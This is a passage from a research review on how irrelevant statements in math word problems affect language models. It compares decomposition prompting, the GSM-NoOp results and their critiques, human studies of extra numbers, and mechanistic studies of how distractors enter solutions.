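The 2024 comparisons are also dated, but they used newer models and different distractors. *GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) rewrote each GSM8K test question in eight ways, one of which was to insert a distractor. GPT-4 drafted the changes and human annotators corrected them. In one distractor, a woman who sells eggs gives two of them to her parrot, and a neighbor then gives her two more. A model can subtract two, add two and still get the right answer, so it doesn't have to ignore every distractor to be correct.

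GPT-3.5-Turbo solved the clean versions of 89 out of 120 questions with either chain-of-thought or least-to-most prompting. With distractors added, it solved 76 using chain-of-thought. Li and colleagues report 65.52% for least-to-most, but no whole number of questions out of 120 gives that percentage. Their average over all eight kinds of change implies 65.0%, or 78 questions, two more than chain-of-thought. They also compared the methods on GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, and describe chain-of-thought and least-to-most as behaving alike and doing poorly on distractors.

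A more elaborate form of decomposition did no better. In a method that Li and colleagues built, GPT-3.5-Turbo first extracted the main facts, then alternated between setting a subgoal and calculating it, with a check on each calculation. The prompt included an instruction to look out for irrelevant distractions. The method solved 92 questions without distractors, three more than chain-of-thought, and 75 with distractors, one fewer than chain-of-thought. It did better than chain-of-thought on questions with distractors only with repeated sampling, by 85 to 74.

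Plan-and-Solve prompting is similar to least-to-most but simpler. It uses no exemplars and tells the model to plan how to divide the task into subtasks, then carry out the plan. Wu, Shen and Jiang (2024), in *Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions*, compared it with zero-shot chain-of-thought on two samples from GSM-IC, one of two-step problems and one of longer ones. The GSM8K column is included for comparison, but its problems are not the GSM-IC problems with the irrelevant information removed.

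| Model and method | GSM-IC, two steps | GSM-IC, longer | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, zero-shot chain-of-thought | 70.7 | 62.5 | 60.8 |
| text-davinci-003, Plan-and-Solve | 70.9 | 63.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, zero-shot chain-of-thought | 87.0 | 82.0 | 78.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Plan-and-Solve | 81.4 | 73.6 | 75.9 |

With text-davinci-003, planning first (Plan-and-Solve) made no real difference. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it lowered accuracy by 5.6 points on the short perturbed problems and 8.4 on the longer ones, compared with 2.7 on GSM8K. When Wu and colleagues added statements to the prompt identifying the irrelevant facts, the two methods performed equally well on the short problems and Plan-and-Solve was slightly ahead on the longer ones. This would make sense if the plans had been including irrelevant facts, because planning would do no harm once the model knew which facts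 to leave out. Without those statements, planning lowered accuracy most on the longer problems, where least-to-most prompting had helped code-davinci-002 most.

Least-to-most prompting gave the model an example of a good list of subproblems, while Plan-and-Solve let it decide what kind of plan to write. This difference may explain why least-to-most helped in 2023 and Plan-and-Solve did harm in 2024, but no one has tested that explanation by comparing the two methods on the same perturbed problems with the same model.

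The distractors in GSM-IC may also have become so easy that they no longer separate good methods from bad ones. In *Enhancing Robustness in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) reported that these distractors had little effect on GPT-3.5 models. When they wrote new distractors that were closer to the topic and logic of each problem, a GPT-3.5 model's accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting fell from 77.8% to 55.2%.

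Jiang and colleagues also asked the model, as a separate task, whether each problem contained irrelevant information and what it was. The model correctly identified the distractor in 70.3% of the problems that chain-of-thought got wrong only after the distractor was added. This figure deserves some caution because the counts behind it exceed the 500 problems that the paper describes. If it is roughly right, a model can recognize a fact as irrelevant and still use it. A model may therefore use a fact even when its list of subproblems leaves that fact out, as in the case of Lucy's mother's rent.

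### Current models

The 2023 ranking is untested on current models. Recent studies have seldom tried decomposition prompts on problems that contain irrelevant information. They have mostly tried them on problems without it, and have used other prompts when irrelevant information was present.

Two papers tested Plan-and-Solve on problems without added distractors. In *Focused Chain-of-Thought*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) tried it on four sizes of Qwen3, a family of open-weight reasoning models. On three sets of mathematics problems, it produced about the same accuracy and chain length as zero-shot chain-of-thought. The researchers counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts was correct, which can hide small differences in accuracy. *Trace-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) compared Plan-and-Solve and zero-shot chain-of-thought with a method in which one copy of a model writes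 the steps and another carries them out. It used 200 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, a harder benchmark.

Among studies of distractors, *GSM-Plus-BN* (Paul, Karim and colleagues, 2026) translated GSM-Plus into Bangla and tested six open-weight models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Chain-of-thought improved most of the models over direct answering, but the study did not test a decomposition prompt. Qu and Gomes (2026) also tested only direct answering and chain-of-thought.

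The old ranking may no longer hold, because Shi and colleagues measured it with one exemplar in the prompt, and exemplars no longer reliably help. *STEM* (2025) reports that models of several sizes did better on GSM8K and MATH with a plain question than with worked examples that included reasoning chains. One suggested cause is that examples can mislead the model when their format or difficulty doesn't match the problem's. Least-to-most prompting may suffer from the same mismatch, since it depends on exemplars to show what a list of subproblems should look like.

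Reasoning models may also break a problem into parts unprompted, which would explain why a planning instruction made no difference to Qwen3. A decomposition prompt would then help only if it changed the model's input. Struppek and colleagues tried a method of this kind, in which the model first copies the facts it needs into a short list and then solves the problem from that list alone. In the Elsa and Anna problem, a correct list would leave out the peaches, so the second stage could not add them. Accuracy was mostly the same as with zero-shot chain-of-thought, and the chains were about a third to a half as long when another model had prepared the list. But the problems were standard ones, so this method has also not been tested on problems designed to include distractors.

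## Are the models reasoning badly or reading ambiguous problems sensibly?

GSM-NoOp, the benchmark that includes the kiwi problem, marks 185 as wrong whether the model reasoned badly or sensibly assumed that the small kiwis don't count. So whether its results show bad reasoning depends on how many of its added statements could sensibly be read as relevant.

### Losses on GSM-NoOp

Mirzadeh and colleagues made GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filling in each template 50 times. They built GSM-NoOp by adding irrelevant statements to these templates, such as the remark about the small kiwis. They reviewed ten filled-in samples of each GSM-Symbolic template by hand, but they describe no separate check of how readers would understand the added statements.

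Each prompt included eight worked examples. The scores are for a past generation of models, from 2024 or earlier. All figures are percentages except the points lost.

| Model | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-NoOp | Points lost | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 | 83 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 | 66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 | 59 |
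| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 | 34 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6 | 18.6 | 56.0 | 25 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 | 22 |

The small open models lost most of their accuracy. GPT-4o went from near-perfect scores to missing more than a third of the problems, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost about half as much accuracy as GPT-4o. The paper's headline figure of 65% is Phi-3-mini's drop from its score on the original GSM8K problems.

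Two other printed problems help in judging the added statements. In one, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper at $19, all current prices. The question asks what he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and got $261.90, which is plainly wrong because Liam isn't paying last year's prices.

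In the other problem, someone buys 10 loaves at $9 and 10 muffins at $3, and asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is 90 − 30 = $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. The wording partly explains this, because an "if" clause attached to a question usually affects the answer. A reader could reasonably think the comparison covers only the food the buyer keeps.

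### Statistical objections

One detailed criticism of the paper concerned its statistics rather than its wording. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov reanalyzed the published scores in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025). Mirzadeh and colleagues had found that a model's accuracy varied across the 50 versions of GSM-Symbolic, which differ only in names and numbers, and had taken this as a sign of fragile reasoning. But a model that makes occasional arithmetic slips will vary anyway. If it solves each problem with probability p, the number it solves out of N has variance

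$$N\,p\,(1-p).$$

With an expected accuracy of 80% on 100 problems, the standard deviation is 4 problems, so any score from 72% to 88% would be unremarkable. The actual scores tended to vary less than that.

Ivanova and colleagues also tested whether models did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on the 100 original problems. Only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse, and one did significantly better. Across all 25, they found weak evidence of a general decline, which larger numbers in the GSM-Symbolic problems might partly explain. One original problem is about 62 toys, but its template allows only totals between 100 and 500. They estimated that arithmetic slips on the larger numbers would by themselves lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on that template by 4.5 points. The model's measured decline over the whole benchmark was 5.9 points.

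In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied to their critics that a solver who truly understood a problem would get it right every time, whatever names it contained. On that view, reasoning should not be modeled as a fixed chance of success. They conceded that the declines are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

In the 2026 retest by Długosz and colleagues, the significant declines seemed to have different causes in different models. Phi-2's decline disappeared when the model wrote code and an interpreter did the arithmetic. Only Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral behaved as if they were reproducing learned patterns. All the models were open and had fewer than 30 billion parameters. The retest changed only names and numbers and did not add irrelevant clauses, so it is not evidence for or against the main result of GSM-NoOp.

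That result holds despite the statistical objections. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp than on GSM8K. A rough check on GPT-4o supports this. Even if only the 100 templates count as separate observations, the standard error of its 63.1% score on GSM-NoOp is about 5 points, and its score fell by 32 points. Larger numbers in the problems are also unlikely to explain the drop, because GPT-4o scored 94.9% on GSM-Symbolic, which supplied the templates for GSM-NoOp.

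### A rerun without the doubtful statements

Apple did not release GSM-NoOp, so researchers who repeated the experiment in March 2026 had to make their own version. They took 1,000 problems from GSM-Symbolic, ten for each template. Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's leading model, added an irrelevant but plausible numerical statement to each one. The researchers gave it the examples from Apple's paper and told it to avoid ambiguity. After they dropped malformed output, 945 problems remained.

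Two models then audited the statements, labeling each one as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. One was Opus itself and the other was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The main analysis used GPT-5.5's labels, so that the model deciding what was ambiguous came from a different family than the one that had written the statements. GPT-5.5 passed only 117 of the 945, or 12%. These are some of the statements on each side of the line:

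| Kept as irrelevant | Discarded as ambiguous |
|---|---|
| A store gives 15% off orders of 50 or more anchors (the order is smaller) | Three of Qasim's baskets turned out to be 2-pointers, not 3-pointers |
| Luis took 3 unpaid days off in February (the question is about a later total) | The same bags held 8 kg each last season |
| Four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls | The items were on sale for €12 each last month |

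The researchers tested GPT-4o, Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, using eight exemplars as Apple had. On the unaudited problems, the loss was almost as large as in the original paper. On the 117 audited problems, it was between 0 and 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero for any of the three models. The researchers concluded that the models had reasonably used information that might have mattered.

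However, the discarded statements did not always mislead the models. If GPT-4o's accuracy on the unaudited set matched its 63.1% in Apple's paper, it must have given the intended answer to nearly 60% of the discarded problems. That would mean it often ignored statements that GPT-5.5 classed as arguably relevant.

### Problems with the audit

The researchers took the similar loss on unaudited problems as a sign that their statements resembled Apple's. This is some evidence, but two sets can produce the same loss for different reasons. One might contain mostly ambiguous statements, and the other mostly irrelevant ones that mislead models. Without Apple's data, outsiders can't tell what share of the original problems would pass an audit.

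A sample of 117 is also small. At about 95% accuracy, the margin of error is roughly 4 points in either direction, and wider if many of the problems share templates. The test can rule out a loss of 32 points but could easily miss a loss of 3 or 4.

The two auditors also disagreed a good deal. Opus kept 36% of the statements, three times as many as GPT-5.5, and the kappa between them was 0.32. Kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

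$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p₀ is the share of statements the two auditors agree on, and pₑ is the share they would agree on if each assigned its labels at random in its usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If the auditors choose only between keeping and discarding a statement, pₑ is about 0.61, because two auditors who discard most statements will often agree by chance. A kappa of 0.32 then means they agreed on about 73% of the statements.

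Most of that disagreement seems to come from GPT-5.5 being stricter. Even if Opus had kept every statement that GPT-5.5 kept, the kappa would have been only 0.40, because Opus kept so many others. On the same assumption, about 102 of the 117 statements passed both audits. The loss was also indistinguishable from zero on the roughly 340 statements that Opus kept, which makes sample size less of a concern. But Opus wrote those statements and was also one of the three models tested.

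A bigger problem is that the auditors were language models. GPT-5.5 discards a statement when it finds a plausible use for it, and a model gives the wrong answer when it finds such a use and acts on it. If language models share a tendency to find uses for irrelevant statements, the audit will remove the statements that mislead them. Suppose a model fails 300 of the 945 problems because of the added statements, and people would find only 100 of those statements ambiguous. An auditor that discards all 300 would eliminate the measured loss in accuracy, even though 200 of the errors were plain mistakes.

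Some of the discarded statements fit this worry. The correction to Qasim's baskets may well change his score, so GPT-5.5 was right to remove it. But few people would use last season's weight for this season's bags. It is unclear why GPT-5.5 discarded that statement but kept the one about Luis's days off in February, since both are about the past. The same audit might well have discarded Liam's inflation problem, where o1-preview was simply wrong.

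Researchers could get an independent standard by giving each perturbed problem to several people, without a warning, and recording their answers. An added statement is irrelevant in practice if nearly everyone ignores it, and the problem is ambiguous if people split between two answers. The most useful cases would be statements that GPT-5.5 discarded but people ignored without difficulty. Frequent model errors on these would be evidence of bad reasoning, while errors only where people also split would support the sensible-reading view. The labelers should not know which problems the models got wrong. Their agreement, measured with kappa, would also show how clear the idea of an irrelevant statement is.

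### What people do with extra numbers

The case that models read ambiguous problems sensibly rests on the conversational norm of relevance. Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues (2024), in *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math*, argue that mathematics has such norms too, because people write it for other people. They had GPT-4o write word problems for 1,000 pairs of equations, each pair being the same equation in two orders, and then work out the equation from each word problem. It recovered the original order 52% of the time and the reversed order only 0.2% of the time.

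The word problems evidently carried information about the order of the equation, even though that order makes no mathematical difference. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that extraneous information can also affect how a reader interprets a problem, and that sensitivity to such cues may be useful rather than a defect. They did not test this with distractors. Their experiment makes it more plausible that models pick up conversational cues from problems, but it doesn't show that such a cue led o1-mini to subtract the kiwis.

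A research review, *Word problems*, reports that extra information made students' solutions less accurate because students believe they should use every number. This fits poorly with the suggestion that years of school tests teach people to answer 190, since tests in which every number matters could just as well teach students to subtract the small kiwis.

Hickendorff (2021), in *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, found that extra numbers had little effect on accuracy among 444 Dutch pupils in grades 3 to 6. In one problem, 684 contestants start a cycling race, 248 drop out, and the pupils work out how many finish. Another version adds that the contestants came from 10 countries. Average accuracy was lower with the extra number, at 45.0% compared with 48.8% on one-step problems and 32.2% compared with 35.6% on two-step problems. These differences were not statistically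 significant, but accuracy was lower in all four grades and for both kinds of problem, so there may be a small effect.

Hickendorff suggests that Dutch pupils may cope well because their lessons include many realistic situations. Earlier studies of other unusual problems found more careless answers. In one problem, Brian lives 17 km from school and Sylvia lives 8 km from it. When asked how far apart the two live, experienced pupils tend to answer 17 − 8 = 9, without considering that the homes might be on opposite sides of the school. This looks much like what Mirzadeh and colleagues describe in language models, where familiar wording triggers an operation.

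The pupils kept 90 to 92% of their accuracy when a problem contained an extra number, whereas GPT-4o kept 66% on GSM-NoOp. The comparison is unfair to GPT-4o, however, because a count of countries is much easier to ignore than a remark that some of the kiwis are small. Without any distractor, even the sixth graders solved only 75.6% of the one-step word problems, so unreliable answers don't by themselves show that a solver cannot reason.

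There is less evidence about adults. The psychological studies that Shi and colleagues cite predate GSM-NoOp, and Mirzadeh and colleagues report no human scores on it, so it is unclear how many adults would answer 185.

### How later datasets check their distractors

A distractor is fair only if it leaves the correct answer unchanged and a competent reader can tell that it does. Later datasets have been checked more carefully for the first condition than for the second.

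In *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5-Turbo both to write distracting statements and to check them. The model first adds a statement to a GSM8K problem, with instructions to keep the solution the same. It then checks whether the statement introduces a new quantity and makes the problem harder. Two more checks cover whether the statement fits the story, changes the reasoning or makes any pronouns ambiguous. If a statement fails, the model tries again with an explanation of what was wrong. In one accepted problem, the task is to find how many slices Albert eats from two large and two small pizzas, and the problem also gives the number of slices in a medium pizza.

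These checks catch some bad statements. One check rejected a problem about Betty saving for a wallet because the model had added an extra $2 from her grandparents, which changed the amount she still needed from $5 to $3. Another printed check, for a problem about lottery tickets with a 10% service fee, is less reassuring because the model's explanation discusses a three-digit serial number that appears nowhere in the problem. Yang, Li and colleagues say that keeping the original solution removes the need to verify it again, and they report no human check of the finished dataset.

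Their rules may also make the problems more ambiguous. They forbid phrases such as "but it isn't counted in", which would make the distractor too easy to spot. But such phrases also clarify the question. In the kiwi problem, adding that Oliver kept the small ones would remove most of the doubt about whether to count them.

Yang, Li and colleagues treat a large loss of accuracy as a sign of good distractors. Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, fell from 62.00% on GSM8K to 40.24% on their problems. The same model lost only 5.75 points on an older dataset, which they criticize for obvious distractors, such as the humidity in a pet shop in a problem about cats. But a dataset with many ambiguous statements or wrongly marked answers would also produce a large loss.

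In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes also rebuilt GSM-NoOp, but with some human checking. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three statements for each template, and Qu and Gomes picked one that did not affect the calculation but was plausible enough to distract. They then read a random sample of the finished problems to confirm that the text sounded natural, the answer was unchanged and the statement was not trivially easy to ignore. The table shows how many percentage points three open models from 2024 lost with these distractors and with the same study's neutral remarks, using chain-of-thought prompting.

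| Added statement | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral remark without digits | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Neutral remark with the distractor's number | 5.2 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Distractor | 17.1 | 30.3 | 15.6 |

The human checks don't rule out ambiguity, because Qu and Gomes did not test how other people would read the distractors. The neutral remarks are more informative because they contain a number but give the reader no reason to use it. The models still lost 2 to 8 points with these remarks, which is 13 to 30% of what they lost with the distractors. A sensible reading of the problem poorly explains this loss. Ambiguity, poor selection of facts or both could explain the rest. In the 2026 rerun, GPT-4o and the two Claude models lost at most 2 points on the statements that passed the audit, so stronger models may have less trouble with a number that has no plausible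 use.

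## How an irrelevant quantity enters a written solution

A written solution can help show where an error occurred. In one problem from Shi and colleagues, three prompting methods each produced a different wrong answer after one sentence was added. Maria spends $8 on a bar of soap that lasts 2 months, and the question is how much she will spend on soap in a year. She needs 12 / 2 = 6 bars, so the answer is $48. The distractor is that Maria's neighbor buys a new shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months.

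### The soap problem

| Method | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought, clean problem | 8 × 12 / 2 | $48 |
| Chain-of-thought, perturbed problem | 8 × 12 | $96 |
| Least-to-most, perturbed problem | 8 × 10 = 80, then 80 × 12 | $960 |
| Program, perturbed problem | 2 × 12 = 24 bars, then 8 × 24 | $192 |

These solutions come from a model that OpenAI retired long ago, so they don't show how often current models fail. They are, however, short enough to trace by hand.

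With least-to-most prompting, the model's first subproblem was how much Maria spends on soap every 10 months. It then wrote that she buys a new bar every 10 months, but that figure is about the neighbor's shampoo. Even if Maria did buy one $8 bar every 10 months, she would spend $8 in that time, not $80, and about $9.60 a year. The model multiplied $8 by 10 and then by 12 to get $960, a hundred times the yearly amount.

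The chain-of-thought solution copied out the whole problem, including the detail about the neighbor, and then multiplied $8 by 12, as if each bar lasted one month instead of two. Its calculation left out the irrelevant 10, but also the necessary 2. The program left out the 10 and kept the 2, but it multiplied 2 by 12 instead of dividing 12 by 2, giving Maria 24 bars instead of 6.

Shi and colleagues attribute all three errors to the added sentence. Their evidence is good for the chain-of-thought error, because the same prompt produced $48 without the sentence. Random variation can't explain the change, since the model always chose the most probable next piece of text. They don't print the other two methods' answers to the clean soap problem. The program prompt failed 17 of the benchmark's 100 clean problems, so it might have failed this one anyway.

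### Open use, replacement and disturbance

In some solutions the model uses the distractor openly and gives a bad reason for it, as o1-mini did when it wrote that the small kiwis had to be subtracted. In another GSM-IC problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. The distractor is that twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times Jessica's age. With least-to-most prompting, the model correctly worked out that Claire is 18. It then used the father's age in the rest of the solution, reached an equation of the form 3J + 6 = 3J + 4, which no age satisfies, and concluded that Jessica is 2. A reader can easily find this mistake because the written solution mentions the father.

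However, a chain can mention a distractor without using it. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that nearly every chain mentioned the irrelevant text added to questions about images, so readers can't use a mention to decide which answers to distrust.

The error in the soap solution that reached $960 is harder to catch because the irrelevant number replaced the right one. The solution never mentions the neighbor, so the sentence about buying a bar every 10 months reads like a fact copied from the problem, and a reader has to check the problem to discover that it isn't. The least-to-most solution for Lucy's bank balance has a similar error, except that it used the irrelevant number in addition to the right ones. It subtracted 10 without mentioning her mother's rent.

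Irrelevant facts about a neighbor or a relative may be especially likely to enter a solution, because they give the model a second quantity of a similar kind. On Al Nazi and colleagues' benchmark, distractors about a related person or thing produced the highest error rates, between 46% and 94% depending on the type of model, compared with 24% to 81% for distractors that gave an irrelevant attribute. The ranges overlap a lot, so the type of model matters at least as much as the type of distractor.

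A distractor can also cause an error without entering the arithmetic. The $96 answer is one example, but the program for Jessica's age is a better one because Shi and colleagues also print the clean version. The program added 6 to Claire's age and returned 24 on the clean problem, but subtracted 6 and returned 12 on the perturbed one. The perturbed version also had a line that set the father's age to three times Jessica's, but nothing used that line, so deleting it would not change the output. The mistake is the minus sign, which involves only relevant numbers. Tracing which numbers fed into the answer would therefore not reveal the distractor's effect, even though removing it from the problem restores the right answer.

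Replacement and disturbance are both forms of silent use, in which an irrelevant fact affects the answer without any claim or argument in the chain that it is relevant. Shi and colleagues say models commonly calculate with the irrelevant number, but they don't count how often each kind of error occurs.

### How one wrong choice leads to valid steps

A language model writes each step from the problem and everything it has written so far. If the problem is x and the steps are s₁ to sₖ, the probability of the whole chain is

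$$P(s_1,\dots,s_k \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(s_i \mid x, s_1,\dots,s_{i-1}).$$

Once the model has written that Maria buys a bar every 10 months, that false statement is part of the input for every later step, alongside the true facts in the problem. If the model calculated carefully from there, it would get 12 / 10 = 1.2 bars a year and then 1.2 × $8 = $9.60, which is wrong even though each step follows from the one before.

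In Lucy's solution, a real case, the sum that gave $66 is correct arithmetic, and the program for the same problem is valid Python that subtracts 10 on a line of its own. A checker that only tested whether each line followed from the previous ones would miss the mistake in choosing which quantity from the problem to subtract.

An ordinary chain also has no place where the model must mark a fact as irrelevant. It leaves the rent out simply by never mentioning it, and nothing requires it to settle the matter before it starts calculating. If it leaves the rent out of the first sum, it can still bring it into the next. Suppose the model lets the distractor in with probability h at each step, independently of the other steps. It then gets through k steps without it with probability

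$$(1-h)^k.$$

With a hypothetical h of 3%, the result is 94% for two steps and 81% for seven. On this account, distractors should reduce accuracy more on longer problems.

We know how a model generates text from its design. It is less certain that the errors come from the missing decision about which quantities are relevant. Al Nazi and colleagues got better results by making the model label each quantity, but their models also had extra training in writing graphs, which may have helped in other ways.

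The idea that training problems taught models to use every number is still a conjecture. Yang and colleagues had no access to the training data of the models they prompted, so they couldn't tell whether a model's behavior with distractors came from general ability or from similar problems in that data. A direct test would train two models from scratch in the same way, except that one would be trained only on problems that need every number. Yang and colleagues did train models with and without distractors, but they started from a Llama model already trained on a large body of text.

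### Adding distractors one at a time

GSM-IC adds one irrelevant sentence to each problem. Yang and colleagues built their graph-based benchmark, GSM-DC, to vary the number of irrelevant quantities, or distractors, and to check every step of a solution automatically. A distractor can depend on quantities in the solution, but the solution never depends on a distractor, so adding distractors doesn't change the answer. Yang and colleagues use a template to write a sentence for each quantity, then shuffle the sentences.

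In one printed problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets. The Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The question is how many Meat Markets the Arts Campus has. The benchmark keeps only the remainder after division by 5 (arithmetic modulo 5), so the answer is 1 rather than 16. One distractor gives the number of T&T Supermarkets on another campus. Another defines the number of Seafood Supermarkets as the sum of all three quantities in the solution.

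This design makes it harder to attribute models' errors to sensible readings of ambiguous problems. A reader might sensibly leave small kiwis out of a count of kiwis, but a Seafood Supermarket has no plausible bearing on the number of Meat Markets when the problem defines both.

Yang and colleagues use three scores. Path accuracy requires selecting the right quantities, step accuracy also requires correct arithmetic, and answer accuracy requires only the right final answer.

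One GPT-4o-mini solution used exactly the right quantities but calculated 3 − 4 as 0, when the answer modulo 5 is 4. It therefore passed on path accuracy but failed on the other two scores.

The study tested six models on problems with two to five steps and 1 to 15 distractors, using 100 problems for each combination. The prompt included five worked examples and a description of how the items in the problem were related. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with 1 distractor to 19% with 15, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Both drops are 24 points, which is too large to be due to chance with samples this large. The two models date from early 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

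The prompting test had no condition without distractors, so we can't tell how much of the failure with one distractor came from the distractor and how much from the odd wording and unfamiliar arithmetic. Fifteen distractors also make a problem much longer, so some of the decline may come from length alone.

Step and path accuracy are also stricter than most users would be. A chain that calculated the number of Seafood Supermarkets but never used it would fail both, even if its answer was right. Answer accuracy also fell but stayed relatively high, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the worked examples teaching the models the answer format. Luck may also have helped, since a faulty chain that picked one of the five possible answers at random would be right a fifth of the time.

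Path accuracy can miss a disturbance because it ignores which operation the model chose. Comparing it with step accuracy helps to detect these cases. The model that Yang and colleagues trained only on clean problems made extra arithmetic errors, which suggests that disturbance isn't limited to two or three printed examples.

They also report that extra distractors did more harm on problems with more steps, as the rough calculation above predicts. But in *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025) found that losses on GSM8K depended little on the number of steps. They filled up to 90% of the model's input with encyclopedia pages, financial documents and news articles, and introduced them as context that "you may find useful". GPT-4o gave 62.5% fewer correct answers, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, gave only 3.6% fewer.

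The two results may not conflict. A news article contains no quantity that fits into a sum about eggs, so there is little reason for the risk to grow with each calculation. Reading so much text may be a separate difficulty that affects short and long problems equally. Chatziveroglou and colleagues had only 56 problems per test, with a single example of a few of the longest kinds, so they could easily have missed an effect of length.

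### Whether a model marks facts as relevant before it writes

A chain doesn't have to mark which quantities are relevant, but the model might still work this out internally. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, looked for this in small transformers, the type of network behind large language models. They trained the networks from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. Their sentence templates were later reused in GSM-DC.

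In one study, networks were trained on problems that included quantities the answer didn't depend on, with solutions that calculated only what was needed. If X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the question asks for Y, the solution calculates X and Y and leaves out E. The networks learned to leave out unneeded quantities, even on problems that needed more operations than any in their training data. Since a network had to choose what to calculate first, it seemed to identify which quantities mattered before it began the solution.

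Ye and colleagues cut off the text of each problem just before the solution and added the name of one quantity. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from the network's internal activity, whether the answer depended on that quantity. On problems like those in training, the classifier was right more than 99% of the time. It did much worse with an untrained network, so the information came from what the network had learned.

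When Ye and colleagues swapped the question for one about a different quantity, the networks sometimes calculated quantities they didn't need. In one set of correct solutions, they wrote 1,280 unneeded quantities, and the classifier had marked 1,018 of them as needed before the solution began. Across all quantities in those problems, the classifier was right about 90% of the time. Many of the unnecessary steps therefore reflected a wrong selection that the network had made before it started writing.

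Putting the question before the facts made needed quantities easier to identify from the network's internal activity. On the harder problems with swapped questions, the classifier's accuracy rose from about 90% to between 96% and 97%. One possible reason is that when the facts come first, the network processes them before it has read the question that determines which ones matter. But the solutions contained about as many unneeded quantities as before.

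In *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* (2024), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objects to almost everything about the study. He calls the problems nonsense. All their sentences follow one template, and the arithmetic is modulo 23, so if seven children have 20 cookies each, they have 2 cookies in total. Davis argues that a network trained only on such problems isn't a language model, and that its behavior reveals little about systems trained on ordinary text.

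Davis discusses a GSM8K problem in which Mrs. Lim milks her cows twice a day and the morning and evening amounts are given. A reader needs common sense to see that the answer should not be multiplied by 2. In the artificial problems, following the stated dependencies is enough. The soap problem is more like Mrs. Lim's, because the solver has to understand that a neighbor's shampoo has nothing to do with Maria's soap.

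Davis accepts that the networks learned to write the shortest solutions, and that they must have worked out what was needed before they started. The study is therefore good evidence that a transformer can represent relevance in advance, but weak evidence that large language models do so with ordinary problems. Davis's objection also partly applies to GSM-DC, which has the same stilted sentences and modular arithmetic, although Yang and colleagues prompted real language models.

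### Changing the plan inside a large model

A classifier can find information in a model that the model never uses. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes avoided this problem by changing the activity inside Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model. They found that distractors corrupt the model's plan of operations. This plan is complete before the numbers enter at layer 40, so the damage occurs before that point.

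They then looked for the parts of the model responsible. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. In each wrong solution, Qu and Gomes found the first sentence that contained the distractor's number and examined the model's state just before it. They scored each head h by how much its reading of the distractor pushed the model toward starting that sentence. In simplified notation, the score is

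$$D_h = \sum_{p \in C} a_h(r,p)\, w_h(p,t),$$

where C is the set of words in the distractor, r is the position just before the sentence and t is the sentence's first word. The weight a is how strongly the head attends to word p from position r, and w is how much the information it carries from there favors t. A positive score means that the head promotes the step that brings in the distractor, and a negative score means that it opposes it.

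In the planning layers, 163 heads promoted the step and 134 opposed it. When Qu and Gomes doubled the output of the opposing heads, the model corrected 51% of its wrong answers. Doubling the output of a similar number of randomly chosen heads outside those layers corrected 19%. The difference shows that the opposing heads have some influence on the errors. The 19% also suggests that the model only narrowly favored a fair share of its wrong answers, so almost any disturbance could reverse them.

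The heads don't divide cleanly into helpful and harmful ones. Doubling those that promoted the distractor also corrected 33% of the wrong answers, since each head does more than the score measures. With all 297 heads switched off, the model still solved only 2% of the clean problems it had previously solved, compared with 98% when as many random heads were switched off. These heads seem to be the ones that ordinarily plan solutions, and the distractor interferes with that planning. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found a related pattern in reasoning models, where attention to distractors was far higher in wrong answers than in right ones.

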